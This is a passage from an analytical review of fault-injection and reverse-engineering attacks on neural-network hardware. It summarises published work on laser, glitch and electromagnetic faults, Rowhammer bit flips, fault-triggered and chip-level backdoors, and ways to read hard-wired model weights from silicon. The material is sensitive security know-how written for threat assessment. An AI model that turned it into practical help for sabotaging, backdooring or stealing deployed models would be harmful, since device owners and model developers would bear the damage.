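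A real attacker would also need to know how much current the laser injects. The formula magnifies any error in that figure. If the attacker overestimates the current by 10%, a 10 kΩ memristor appears to be about 11.1 kΩ. The current could vary with the laser spot's position, so the attacker might need to calibrate on a similar crossbar with known resistances.

A more serious difficulty is that the simulation injected current into individual cells, although under the threat model, pinpointing them is impractical. A wide spot of light would disturb several cells in the same column, and the attacker would see only their combined effect. With 10 µA injected into each, a 5 kΩ and a 20 kΩ memristor would together change the output by about 2.29 + 0.68 = 2.97 µA. Two 8.6 kΩ memristors would produce nearly the same change. The attacker might be able to separate the cells' effects by moving the spot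 in overlapping steps, since each position gives a different combination, but would need to know how the light spreads across the cells. The paper does not simulate this.

If the cells were half a micrometre apart, which is only an assumption, a 1-micrometre spot would cover about three of them and a 50-micrometre spot would cover nearly 8,000, about a quarter of the array.

### Changing a weight permanently

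In a second simulation, Rahman and Burleson used a memristor model whose resistance changes when enough current flows through it. Small currents had little effect, but 1.2 milliamperes raised the resistance from 138 to 336 ohms, where it stayed. They report this as a weight alteration of about 143%. But the crossbar stores a weight as a conductance, the inverse of resistance, so the stored value falls by 59%.

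The current in this result is 30 times the largest used to derive the formula, and the resistances are far below the 5 to 20 kΩ of the earlier experiment. The simulations therefore don't show that an attacker could read a particular memristor with a weak beam and then rewrite it with a stronger one. A strong, wide beam could also alter many neighbouring weights at once, which might spoil the network's accuracy but would not give the attacker control over a chosen weight.

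The basic effect has some experimental support. In *Evaluation of the Sensitivity of RRAM Cells to Optical Fault Injection Attacks*, Petryk, Dyka and colleagues (2021) used a laser to change the state of fabricated memristor memory cells. These cells were made in a 250-nanometre process, much coarser than the simulated one, and stored bits instead of a network's weights. A survey, *Understanding the Security Landscape of Embedded Non-Volatile Memories* (2025), describes later work by Kumar and others in which cells in the high-resistance state were far more vulnerable to temporary faults than cells in the low-resistance state. If this also holds for analog weights, the same beam could disturb some weights much more than others, which would make a single calibration formula less reliable.

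### Neural networks on real chips

No published experiment appears to have recovered the layout of a fabricated neural-network chip and used it to aim a fault. No one seems to have used a laser on a working memristor crossbar to read or rewrite its weights, or on a fabricated spiking chip to disturb its current drivers. Kučerák and colleagues divide fault studies of neural networks into simulations, prototypes on FPGAs and experiments on packaged chips. The packaged chips they discuss are a general-purpose microcontroller and the Neural Compute Stick's processor, whose floorplan is not public.

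An FPGA experiment comes closest to testing what an attacker could do with a known layout. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* mentions researchers who placed each layer of a network in its own part of an FPGA and tested the layers separately under a laser. They already knew where each layer was, whereas an attacker with someone else's chip would first have to find the layers.

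Even with a perfect map, the AES result might not carry over to a neural network, because networks tolerate single errors better than ciphers do. In *DeepLaser*'s simulations, the attacker sometimes had to disturb up to 40% of the neurons in the last hidden layer to make the network misclassify half its inputs. A map can show where all those neurons are, but a laser usually hits one place at a time. The equipment described in *An Overview* has two independent spots, and even that is uncommon.

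In the spiking network simulated by Nagarajan and colleagues, attacks on the excitatory layer reduced accuracy only when they reached at least 90% of its 100 neurons. If each neuron has a metal membrane capacitor 22 to 32 micrometres on a side, the capacitors alone fill a square 220 to 320 micrometres on a side, and a 50-micrometre spot would cover at most 4% of it. An attacker who knew exactly where the layer was still could not hit enough of it at once, unless the disturbance spread through the power wiring.

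## How far can an attacker get without reverse engineering the chip?

Without first recovering the chip's layout, researchers have made working neural-network hardware misread images, give the same answer to every input and, with a planted backdoor, return a class they chose in advance. They disturbed the whole chip at a well-chosen moment, searched its surface for a spot that responded, or got the information they needed from another source. These methods usually give the attacker less control over the network's answer, and some are also less reliable or easier to notice.

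### Choosing the moment instead of the place

An attacker using a voltage or clock glitch controls only its timing, but on a microcontroller that is often sufficient. *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports an attack on softmax, run on an ARM Cortex-M4, in which a glitch ends the summing loop after the first class. A clock glitch cut accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits from 97.74% to 9.77%. A network that always answered 0 would score 9.8%, because 980 of the test digits are zeros, so the glitch worked as intended on nearly every image. A voltage glitch at the same point cut accuracy to 12.51%, but it often made the device stop responding, which an owner would notice.

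The attacker can also let the loop run longer. If it ends after four classes, the network can output only 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it misclassifies every digit from 4 upwards. Clock glitches caused this misclassification every time on the digits they could affect, and voltage glitches did so 81.52% of the time. The attacker still can't choose which of the four digits the network outputs. Because most classifiers end with softmax, the attack depends little on the rest of the network, and it also reduced three larger networks to about 10% accuracy. *Clock Glitch Fault Attacks on Deep Neural Networks and Their Countermeasures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extended the clock-glitch attack to the colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and to tasks with only two classes.

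An FPGA accelerator does many calculations at once, so one glitch corrupts many of them. Even so, two clock-glitch attacks on FPGAs gave the attacker some control over which classes were affected. One of them, *Derailed* (Ordoñez and Yang, 2024), attacked AMD's Deep-learning Processing Unit, a ready-made accelerator design that users load onto an FPGA. In the network's last layer, the accelerator computes the scores of 1,000 classes in order, in groups of up to 16. A glitch at the right moment raises some of the scores in one group, and the network's answer then usually falls in that group.

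Ordoñez and Yang located the last layer by trying glitches throughout the run and measuring accuracy. In all three networks they tested, accuracy fell most when the glitch came near the end, to 10% for ResNet-50, 15% for MobileNetV2 and 20% for InceptionV1. Within the last layer, later glitches favoured classes further along the class list. Up to 93% of inputs were assigned to classes in the range the attacker had picked. The attack needs precise timing because the last layer takes only 0.4% to 1.2% of the run, based on the published start and end times.

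Ordoñez and Yang call this a black-box attack because it needs neither the network's architecture nor its weights. It still needs some knowledge of the hardware, which they took from the accelerator's specifications. They also built the glitch circuit into the same FPGA, and the accelerator signalled when a run began. They suggest that an attacker could detect the start from the power consumption instead.

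The other attack lets the attacker choose which digit the network misses, but not what it answers instead. *Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) targeted argmax, the step that returns the class with the highest score. A single clock glitch during the comparison made the accelerator skip a chosen class 80% to 87% of the time, without causing errors in the other classes. The paper reports that accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 7.7% and 14.7%. These figures probably describe the attacked class alone, since they equal 94.7 minus 87 and 94.7 minus 80. Missing most examples of one digit out of ten would lower accuracy over all inputs by only eight or nine percentage points.

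A global disturbance achieves much less without good timing. Ordoñez and Yang describe an experiment in which Givaki and others lowered the supply voltage of an FPGA's on-chip memory. Despite a fault rate of 30%, the network lost only 4.92% of its accuracy, because the faults were random. An earlier clock-glitch attack made a network misclassify 98% of inputs, but it had to disturb the clock for a tenth of the run. An analog spiking chip probably offers fewer useful moments to attack than any of these devices, because its neurons work in parallel rather than in a fixed order. The simulated whole-chip attack on spiking neurons did not test this, because it changed the supply voltage throughout training.

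A glitch can do lasting harm to a device that keeps learning. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, used voltage and clock glitches on a microcontroller that learned by trial and error. In the simplest version, the device keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation. After every action it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation).

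α sets how fast the device learns, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If a fault sets an action's value in the table to positive infinity, that action ranks above every alternative in the same situation. Any action that leads to that situation also gets an infinite value at its next update, so the error can spread. In a simulated traffic-light controller, one injected infinite value made vehicles wait 148 times as long, although it corrupted less than 4% of the table.

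Slooff and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the table with a small neural network. Glitches during use changed single actions, and glitches during training could leave the network with wrong weights. In the traffic experiment, the controller had only two actions, yet the team found no voltage glitch that reliably forced either one. The team assumes an attacker with "white-box" knowledge, meaning knowledge of the program, not of the chip's layout. As in the FPGA experiments, the device signalled when the targeted function was about to run.

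An attacker who uses voltage glitches to steal a model has the same lack of control. *BarkBeetle* (2025) uses faults to steal decision trees, which are simpler models than neural networks. It presents its voltage glitches mainly as a demonstration. According to the paper, electromagnetic or laser faults should bring the attack much closer to its ideal performance.

An attacker can cause some voltage faults without touching the device. Cloud providers can divide one FPGA between customers, whose circuits are separate but share a power supply. In *PWNN* (2026), Xu, Meschkov and colleagues exploited this with a neural network that looks ordinary and passes the FPGA maker's design checks. Certain inputs make so many of the network's circuits switch at once that the shared voltage drops. The drop caused timing errors in a neighbouring AES circuit, and under some conditions the attacker took less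 than a second to collect the faulty outputs needed to recover the key. Neural networks can also be the target. Ordoñez and Yang mention an earlier attack that overloaded a shared supply and lowered a network's accuracy by at most 14%, but the attacker had to know the network's architecture.

### Searching for a spot that responds

When a disturbance affects only a small area of the chip, an attacker without a layout can move the coil or laser across the chip and record what happens. Bhasin and colleagues did this on an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 running a small digit classifier. They knew the model but not how the chip ran it, and called this a black-box setting. They divided the chip into a 7 by 7 grid of positions, about a millimetre apart on the 8-millimetre-wide chip. They could not tell when the last layer ran, so they fired bursts of pulses to cover the whole run.

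The search took 10 million injections. Most of the faults were outright failures, such as crashes or a model that would not load. The team then repeated promising settings 100 times. Of these repeat injections, 21% caused a misclassification, 32% caused a system error and 47% had no useful effect. The 21% success rate applies to settings found through a long search, and an attacker starting at a random spot would do much worse.

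The misclassifications happened in two ways, and the attacker couldn't choose the resulting class in either. In some runs, a few values in a late layer jumped from around −2 to more than 2,000, and one class scored far above the others. In other runs, many values in an earlier layer changed slightly, by about 1 on average, and the errors added up.

Kučerák and colleagues later studied the same stick with single pulses and larger networks. Over about 16,000 trials, a program that used earlier results to choose where to try next found two sensitive spots about 7 millimetres apart, near opposite sides of the chip. Pulses between them mostly made the stick hang. The team suggests that the arithmetic and memory circuits may lie at the sides and the control circuits in the middle, but without a floorplan this is only a hypothesis.

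At one of the two spots, they then fired 256 single pulses for each network, both during a run and while the stick was idle with the model loaded. The table gives the outcomes as percentages, calculated from their counts.

| Network | Timing of the pulse | No change | Small change in accuracy | Lasting collapse | Stick hangs or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During a run | 57% | Under 1% | 24% | 19% |
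| ResNet-50 | During a run | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | During a run | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

The idle results show that an attacker can succeed without timing the pulse. Once the model is loaded, a single pulse at the right spot can ruin it before the next image arrives.

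When the team fired at 2,750 random positions with the stick idle, three pulses, or about 0.1%, caused a lasting collapse. At the sensitive spot, 18% to 29% did, roughly 170 to 270 times the rate. The random scan also varied the coil's height, so some of its pulses probably failed because the coil was too far away. Even so, knowing the spot helped a great deal, and the team found it without a layout.

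The team could not tell from the search what they had hit. A collapse that lasts until someone reloads the model could come from damaged weights, program instructions or settings, and the measurements cannot show which. The outcome was also hard to control. The team recorded the full outputs for 22 collapses of ResNet-50. In 12 of them, the network gave every image the same class, but that class differed from one collapse to the next although the pulses were identical. In the other ten, the network's answers fell into fewer classes than normal.

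The rates themselves were repeatable. At another position, 64 pulses on each of two days produced almost the same numbers of collapses, hangs and unchanged runs. But all these results come from one stick, so an attacker who practised on a spare might have to search again on the target.

Wu, Ribera and colleagues (2020), in *A Fast Characterization Method for Semi-invasive Fault Injection Attacks*, offer some evidence that results carry over between copies of a chip. They tested how a microcontroller running a cipher responded to lasers of different strengths. A selective search needed 59 test points and two hours, while a full scan of 3,080 points took more than a week. A second chip of the same type gave nearly the same results on the same equipment. However, their method only speeds up the search for a suitable laser strength. They had already chosen to target the circuits that select cells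 in the flash memory, and they name infrared imaging as one way to find such a target.

On a spiking chip, a search might even reveal which output neuron stands for which answer, which a layout does not show. If a laser can keep an output neuron firing, an attacker who scans the neurons and watches the network's answers would find the neuron for 7 when the network keeps answering 7. The same approach might distinguish the current drivers from the neurons. Both ideas are untested.

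### A measured fault as the key to a backdoor

An attacker who cannot control a fault's effect can measure that effect and then prepare the network to respond to it. LATCH, a fault-triggered backdoor that Hommes and colleagues published in July 2026, works this way. Before planting the backdoor, they pulsed a microcontroller while it ran a network and looked for a fault that repeatedly changed one byte to the same unusual value, which they then used as the trigger.

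The precision came from studying individual instructions. To copy an image, for example, the processor loads each pixel into a register, a small store inside it, and then writes the pixel to its new location. In one case, the register held the value of the previous pixel, 54, and the next pixel to load was 73. After the fault, the register held 0. If the processor had skipped the load, the register would still have held 54, so the fault must have changed the data.

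In the network's second convolution, a layer that searches the image for small patterns, a pulse turned one byte of the output into 127. From timing measurements, the team suspected that the pulse had affected one multiply-and-add instruction. They checked this in software by skipping instructions one at a time; skipping the suspected instruction produced 127, while skipping its neighbours gave other values. The team located the fault in the program without knowing which circuit the pulse had disturbed, and a scan over the package was enough to find a position where the pulse worked.

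They planted the backdoor in two ways. In the first, they inserted the trigger value into 10% of the training examples and relabelled those examples as class 7. In the second, they changed some of the trained network's weights by hand, which requires no training data. The table shows how often a single attempt produced the required fault.

| Where the fault strikes | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage glitch |
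|---|---|---|
| Digits, while the device copies the image | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits, first convolution | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits, second convolution | 17.8% | 100.0% |
| Digits, one instruction in the second convolution | 13.0% | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, second convolution | 5.8% | 100.0% |

Whenever the fault occurred in these tests, the network answered with class 7, so the percentages are also the attacker's chance of success per attempt. Even a low rate can be enough if the attacker can keep trying. In the 13% case, the first success came after a median of six attempts, and within ten attempts 76% of the time. At 5.8%, the attacker would need about 12 attempts for a 50% chance of success, if attempts are independent. Some failed attempts reset the chip, which could reveal the attack.

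Voltage glitches hit the convolutions almost every time, even though an attacker can't aim them at a particular position on the chip. This doesn't show that they work better than electromagnetic pulses outside the lab, because the team tested them on a board made for such experiments and ran the processor at less than a quarter of the speed used for the electromagnetic tests. Ordinary boards often have capacitors that steady the supply voltage, which makes voltage glitching harder but doesn't block an electromagnetic pulse from outside.

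LATCH requires no knowledge of the chip's layout, but its other requirements are demanding. The attacker must tamper with the model before deployment, own a copy of the board and know when the targeted operation runs. In the experiments, extra code in the device signalled the start of that operation. Hommes and colleagues consider the attack harder but still feasible without this signal. The electromagnetic attack on the copied image also seems to have relied on filler instructions that the team inserted between loading and storing a pixel, since the faulty value matched part of the code for such an instruction. An attacker who can alter only the model could not add these instructions.

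The attacker also has to choose the target class in advance, so a device with a backdoor for 7 cannot later be made to output 3. But the attack is unusually hard to detect. Hommes and colleagues ran four standard backdoor detectors on their models. When the trigger was in the input image, all four detected the backdoor in the digit network and three detected it in the CIFAR-10 network. When the trigger was in the second convolution, only one detected it in the digit network and none did in the CIFAR-10 network, largely because most of these detectors look for triggers in the input.

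### Getting the information another way

An attacker can often learn the model without opening the chip. The Neural Compute Stick receives its model from the host computer over USB, and Treff found in a thesis that someone who records this traffic can recover the model perfectly. The attacker has to record it while the host is loading the model, and can then test faults on an exact copy.

If there is no such cable to tap, the chip's electromagnetic radiation may reveal the network's structure. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* describes a December 2024 attack on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices. The team held a probe over the chip and recorded the signal while a network ran. They compared the first layer's part of the signal with 5,000 recordings of first layers from an identical device and took the closest match. They used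 that match to choose the 5,000 recordings to compare with the second layer, and repeated the process for each remaining layer.

The method recovered the type, size and other settings of each layer with 99.91% accuracy. These settings describe the model's architecture and don't include its trained weights, although NC State calls this stealing the model. The architecture is enough for some attacks, such as CoarseHammer, but an attacker would also need the weights to search for the most damaging bits.

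An attacker can also use side channels to time faults, whereas experimenters usually rely on a trigger signal. A conference abstract from ICMC describes faults that made a commercial neural processor report nonexistent objects and miss real ones, with high confidence and while it kept running. The team timed these faults by using electromagnetic measurements to identify the current phase of the computation. Such measurements are also hard to notice.

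None of this shows where a circuit is on the chip. The infrared images that Plin used to find a register come closer, because they record where transistors switch. Otherwise, an attacker who doesn't reverse engineer the chip has to get the layout from someone who already has it.

Public documentation helps more with timing than with location. Ordoñez and Yang learned from the specifications of AMD's accelerator how many classes it processes at once, but not where on the silicon it does so. Designers of open hardware publish the circuit description, which gives an attacker roughly what a recovered netlist would. But the positions of the gates depend on the software and manufacturing process used to build a particular chip, so an attacker learns them only if the designers also publish the finished layout files. If they do, reverse engineering adds little beyond checking that the chip matches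 the files.

Chipmakers and hobbyists also publish die photographs with labelled blocks. An attacker could use a label such as "memory" or "neural processor" to decide where to start with a 1-millimetre coil, which might have shortened the search on the Neural Compute Stick. The labels would rarely be precise enough to aim a laser at a single driver, and hobbyists' labels may be guesses.

A leak or an insider could give an attacker the full layout at once. Designers and manufacturers need it to make the chip, and their files include the names of the blocks, which a photograph of the silicon doesn't show. The layout would be at least as precise as one recovered by reverse engineering, but the attacker would depend on another person's access and silence. None of the neural-network attacks described here used a leaked layout, a labelled photograph or an open chip design, so the value of these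 sources to an attacker is still untested.

### Flipping bits without a laboratory

To use Rowhammer, an attacker must run a program on the victim's machine and get the model's data into memory rows that can be made to fail. The attack needs no equipment and no knowledge of where circuits lie on the processor. GPUHammer in 2025 and GPUThor in 2026 showed that it also works on graphics processors.

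Attackers who know the model also need fewer bit flips than before. Hommes and colleagues report that most earlier methods for planting a backdoor through bit flips targeted networks with low-precision weights and needed up to about 100 flips. Two attacks published in 2025 need only one flip, and the first of them worked on a network with full-precision weights. The attacker has to find a bit that is both useful and physically able to flip, which usually requires knowing the weights. CoarseHammer removed the need to know the weights in 2026, but it can only ruin the network's accuracy, not make it give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen.

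A flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model, so the attacker does not have to repeat the attack for every input. But anyone who compares the weights in memory with the original file will find the changed bit. The fault that triggers LATCH leaves no such trace, although planting the backdoor does change the model.

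## What else does the layout of a neural-network chip give away?

A layout shows an attacker where to aim a fault, and on a few chips it also contains the network's weights, so someone who photographs the wiring could copy the model. It can also help someone in the supply chain sabotage the chip before it reaches the buyer, because it shows where an extra circuit would fit.

### When the layout contains the model

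The layout of most accelerators reveals the hardware design but not the model. A GPU loads its weights from memory, so its silicon is the same whichever network it runs. Flash memory and memristors do keep weights on the chip, but they store them as electric charge or as the state of a material, so two chips of the same design have identical wiring even if they hold different models.

An attacker may still be able to read these memories directly. *SNNGX* (2024), which proposes encrypting the weights of spiking networks in resistive memory, assumes an attacker who can probe the circuits and read the weights even when the chip has no power. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes chip cloning, or copying the weights from one chip to another. A layout would help such an attacker find the memory and its connections, but would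 not contain the weights.

Mask ROM, a type of read-only memory, stores its data in the layout. The manufacturer writes the data with photomasks, the stencils that define each layer of a chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. A designer can also build each weight into the circuit that multiplies by it.

| Where the weights are | Example | Does the layout contain them? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate memory chip | GPU | No |
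| Flash or memristors on the chip | Microcontroller, memristor crossbar | No, the attacker must read the cells |
| Mask ROM | Taalas HC1 | Yes |
| Wiring of the multipliers | Proposed designs only | Yes |

### A chip built around one model

In February 2026 the Toronto company Taalas introduced the HC1, a chip that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with eight billion weights that Meta had already published. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* reports that the weights are in mask ROM and that adapting the chip to another model means changing two of its metal layers. Taalas says that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that uses them, but it has not revealed how.

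Copying the weights from an HC1 would be pointless because anyone can download them, but it would matter if a company ordered a chip for a model it keeps private. The Next Platform suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic might do so, but names no such order. Even then, the layout might not contain the whole model, because the HC1 stores fine-tuning, the adjustments a customer makes to a finished model, in working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

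On 6 August, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas and said that it would integrate Taalas's technology into its own line of accelerators. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, up to $1.4 billion of which depends on later conditions.

### Reading a memory from photographs

People have recovered the contents of small mask ROMs from photographs for decades. Many of these ROMs store each bit as the presence or absence of a feature, such as a transistor or a contact, in one cell of a grid. Software lays a grid over the photograph and records a 1 or a 0 for each cell. Someone then works out the order of the bits by tracing the wires that select each row and column, or by trying different orders until the result is a working program. In 2003, a hobbyist known as neviksti recovered the 256-byte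 start-up program of Nintendo's first Game Boy this way.

Storing several bits in one transistor does not necessarily prevent this. Intel's 8087, a math chip from 1980, stored two bits per transistor by varying the transistor's size, and the engineer Ken Shirriff could tell the sizes apart in photographs. Other ROMs store bits as differences in the silicon's composition, which an ordinary photograph does not show. The HC1's weights are probably visible in the wiring, since only metal layers change between models.

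The HC1 is far larger than these chips and has much finer features. At four bits per weight, its ROM would hold 32 billion bits, about 16 million times as many as the Game Boy's start-up program. The chip measures 815 square millimetres, so each weight takes up at most 0.1 square micrometres, equivalent to a square about 320 nanometres wide. That width is shorter than the wavelength of visible light, so the attacker would need an electron microscope.

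The imaging would be slow but not impossible. At 5 nanometres per pixel, one layer of the HC1 takes about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded ten million a second, an assumed but realistic speed, would need 38 days per layer, not counting the time to move between images. Preparing the sample may be harder, because the laboratory has to expose the same thin layer evenly over an area 90 times that of the microcontroller in *DeepLaser*. The HC1's 6-nanometre process also uses FinFETs, which are covered in few of the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed.

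However, an attacker who wants the weights can tolerate more mistakes than one who wants a netlist. If software read 99.999% of eight billion weights correctly, 80,000 would be wrong. A single wrong bit can stop a program from working, but networks with low-precision weights usually survive scattered random errors, as Rakin and colleagues found with the one they tested. An error that shifted a whole row of weights would be more serious, because it would put thousands of correct values in the wrong places.

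The public model could help an attacker decode a later, private one. Someone who photographed an HC1 could compare the patterns in its ROM with Meta's published weights and work out which pattern stands for which value and where each weight goes. The comparison would have to allow for rounding, since Taalas reduced the weights to a few bits each. If a later chip used the same cells, the attacker could use the same mapping from patterns to values to read its weights. Comparing two chips that run different models would also reveal which two metal layers hold the weights, so the attacker could skip imaging the others. Nobody appears to have tried either comparison.

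Photographs of a chip like this could also provide the knowledge of the model that many fault attacks require. An attacker who had decoded the ROM would know the value of every weight and its position on the silicon, and could choose the most damaging ones to disturb with a laser. But the laser spot would be much larger than a single weight. A spot 1 micrometre wide has an area of 0.79 square micrometres and would cover at least seven or eight weights.

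### What extraction might cost

There is no published estimate of what it would cost to extract a model from the HC1, but there is one for a simpler design. In *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, Li (2025) proposes building weights into the logic of a 28-nanometre chip, and estimates that extracting a model from it would cost over $50,000, compared with $2,000 for copying one from software.

In this design, the weight determines the circuit. To multiply a number by 0.375, for example, the chip adds a quarter of the number to an eighth of it. Dividing a binary number by four or eight only shifts its digits, which the chip can do without gates by connecting the wires to different positions. The circuit therefore needs one adder, and an attacker could read the weight from where the wires enter it. Weights close to zero have no circuit.

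Reading such a chip should be harder than reading a ROM of the same size and process, because a ROM is a regular grid, while Li notes that his design needs separate point-to-point wiring. The attacker would have to follow each wire and deal with the same broken and merged connections that make a netlist hard to recover.

The $50,000 figure is uncertain. Li has tested parts of the design on an FPGA and simulated the rest, so there has been no finished chip to take apart. He attributes the cost to specialised reverse-engineering equipment, but the equipment for preparing and imaging a whole chip can cost millions, so an attacker would probably have to rent it or pay a laboratory. The HC1 would presumably cost more to read, because each weight takes up about a fifth of the area it does in Li's design.

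An attacker might also recover some weights without opening the chip or examining its layout. In Li's design, the chip multiplies by the weights while the host computer calculates attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. The host sends the first layer a list of 4,096 numbers and receives the products of that list with two tables of weights. If the computer's owner sent a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, each product should be one row of a table. After sending 4,096 such lists, each with the 1 in a different position, the owner would have both tables. Later layers would be harder to recover this way because their inputs first pass through other calculations on the chip.

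*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) proposes another way of wiring in weights, for OpenAI's openly available GPT-oss 120B. Building a separate multiplier for every weight would require more than 200 sets of photomasks and cost about $6 billion. The proposed chip instead sends all inputs that share a weight value to the same region, counts them and multiplies the count once. Each weight can take only 16 values, so a neuron with 2,880 inputs needs only 16 multipliers. An attacker could learn a weight by tracing its input's wire to a region.

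### Scrambled weights

Designers can scramble the contents of a chip's memory to make a copy less useful to an attacker. Huang and colleagues propose shuffling the weights so that the network computes correctly only with a secret key. An attacker who recovered the layout would see how the key enters the circuit but not the key itself.

The attacker may be able to work out the key with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The usual method needs a netlist and a working chip. The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker runs that input on the chip, and the output rules out at least one of the two keys, and often many others. After enough rounds, every remaining key gives the right output for every input, so the attacker can use any of them.

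*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) cites an attack of this type, *CiMSAT* (Wang, Yang and others, 2024). It uses SAT analysis against defences for in-memory computing chips, a group that includes memristor crossbars.

### Adding a circuit to the chip

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit that an attacker adds during a chip's design or manufacture. The attacker usually works with the layout or netlist files, so they don't need to reverse engineer a finished chip. To make a network misclassify on command, they generally also need to know the model, because the circuit must respond to something the network computes.

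*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker changes the weights of one to three neurons so that a small square in the corner of an image makes their values unusually high. On its own, the altered model still classifies the image correctly. One circuit added to the chip checks those neurons' values. When they are high enough, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

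The first circuit can be tiny because it does no arithmetic. The simplest version checks only a number's sign. It would have to do so before the neuron's activation function, since the usual one turns negative numbers into zero, which has the same sign bit as a positive number. The other versions compare the number's 8-bit exponent with a threshold. The second circuit adds a constant to the exponent of the chosen class's score, and every 1 it adds doubles the score. As described, this helps only if the score is positive, because doubling a negative score lowers it.

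With one altered neuron, the attack succeeded on every triggered image in four datasets, from MNIST digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With three altered neurons in different layers, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Unaltered hardware put at most 0.6% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class. The attack reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than three percentage points. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two standard programs for finding backdoored models, detected none of the altered models, which is unsurprising because the part that causes the wrong answer is on the chip.

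The attacker needs a lot of access. Amgain and colleagues assume the attacker works at the manufacturer or design company and has the model's architecture and weights, a few ordinary images, and the chip's netlist or layout. On an accelerator built for one model, each neuron has a fixed place in the hardware, so the attacker knows where to put the added circuit. On a general-purpose accelerator, software assigns neurons to units, so the attacker must also control that software to send the altered neurons to the units with the Trojan.

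A chip with hard-wired weights would make both conditions easier to meet, because its manufacturer receives the model as part of the layout and no software can move a neuron. The attacker would still have to change a few weights, but could do so in the layout files.

The Trojan increases the chip's area by at most 0.1%. It increases power use by up to 3.4% in an accelerator for the VGG-16 image classifier, but by no more than about 0.05% in the other two accelerators. The Trojan is about the same size in all three, and Amgain and colleagues attribute the difference to the VGG-16 accelerator's unusually compact design. They describe the Trojan as undetectable because normal variation between chips would hide it, but they ran no hardware detection tests. Their reasoning is more convincing for the 0.05% increase than for the 3.4% increase. The figures come from design software for a 45-nanometre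 process, not from a manufactured chip.

On a spiking chip, a Trojan can produce a fault that would otherwise require a laser. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a Trojan hidden inside a single neuron. When that neuron emits a particular sequence of pulses, the added circuit makes it fire continuously, even after the input ends. The researchers choose a sequence that never occurs with the normal data, then use the trained network to compute an input that produces it.

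A Trojan in an output neuron could force a chosen answer, but there are so few output neurons that a defender could inspect them all. Raptis and colleagues therefore recommend a neuron in a middle layer, where the Trojan is harder to find but only makes the network unreliable. To find the most damaging neuron, they simulate the Trojan's effect on each neuron in turn. Software then assigns that neuron to the circuit with the Trojan, so the attacker can add the Trojan before knowing which network the chip will run. This scenario assumes that the attacker both supplies the chip and trains the customer's network. The team demonstrated the attack in simulation on three datasets and designed circuits for both analog and digital chips.

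An attacker may not need to know a model in advance to plant a Trojan that steals it. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a simulated Trojan by Wu and others that exposes an analog accelerator's weights through the chip's power use. The supplier who planted it would need to know where the converters at the neurons' outputs are and have a way to measure the chip's power after the customer loaded the weights.

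## How far does the need for access limit the threat?

An attacker needs access to every device they attack, but has to learn the layout only once for each chip design. Attacking more devices of the same design therefore spreads the work of learning the layout over more targets, but doesn't reduce the access needed for each one.

Some attacks on a whole chip don't need physical access. Breier and Hou describe CLKSCREW, in which software on a Nexus 6 phone pushed the processor's frequency and voltage beyond their recommended limits and corrupted single bytes. Laser attacks, which benefit most from a layout, have no such remote version and so depend most on access.

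### What stands in the way of a laser attack

An attacker has to remove a spiking chip's package before aiming a laser at its current drivers. Breier and Hou call this the main drawback of optical attacks, because it can damage the circuit or the fine wires that connect it, and they think it often makes these attacks impractical outside a laboratory. Hommes and colleagues give the same reason for preferring electromagnetic pulses. The risk is more serious when the attacker is working on the target chip rather than a replaceable spare, because destroying the target ends the attack.

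The cost of a laser is a weaker barrier. Breier and Hou estimate that a working laser setup generally costs about $100,000, compared with $30,000 for electromagnetic pulses, but they also cite a laser setup that cost under $500 and a commercial pulse generator that sells for about $3,300. Voltage glitches are cheaper still. Two teams broke the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with a $30 circuit board, although they needed deep knowledge of the processors.

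Karadağ and colleagues report that recovering a full netlist can require scarce specialists and equipment worth millions. Finding one kind of circuit can be far cheaper. Courbon, who mapped flip-flops without recovering the wiring, describes the sample preparation as "ultra cheap" and says suitable electron microscopes are inexpensive to rent. The high cost of full reverse engineering therefore protects a chip only from attackers who need the netlist.

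Even a well-equipped attacker who buys a device may be able to attack only that one and perhaps a few others, whereas someone who tampers with a chip's design can affect every copy. How much this matters depends on how the attacker's time and money are split between preparation and the attacks themselves.

### A cost the attacker pays once

Because a map made from one sacrificed chip fits every identical copy, the attacker can spread the cost of making it over all the targets:

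cost per target = one-off cost / number of targets + cost of each attack.

The prices in the table are invented for illustration. Recovering the layout costs €200,000, finding a sensitive spot by trial on a spare costs €20,000, and each attack afterwards costs €1,000.

| Number of targets | Cost per target with a recovered layout | Cost per target with a search on a spare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
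| 1 | €201,000 | €21,000 | €180,000 |
| 100 | €3,000 | €1,200 | €1,800 |
| 10,000 | €1,020 | €1,002 | €18 |

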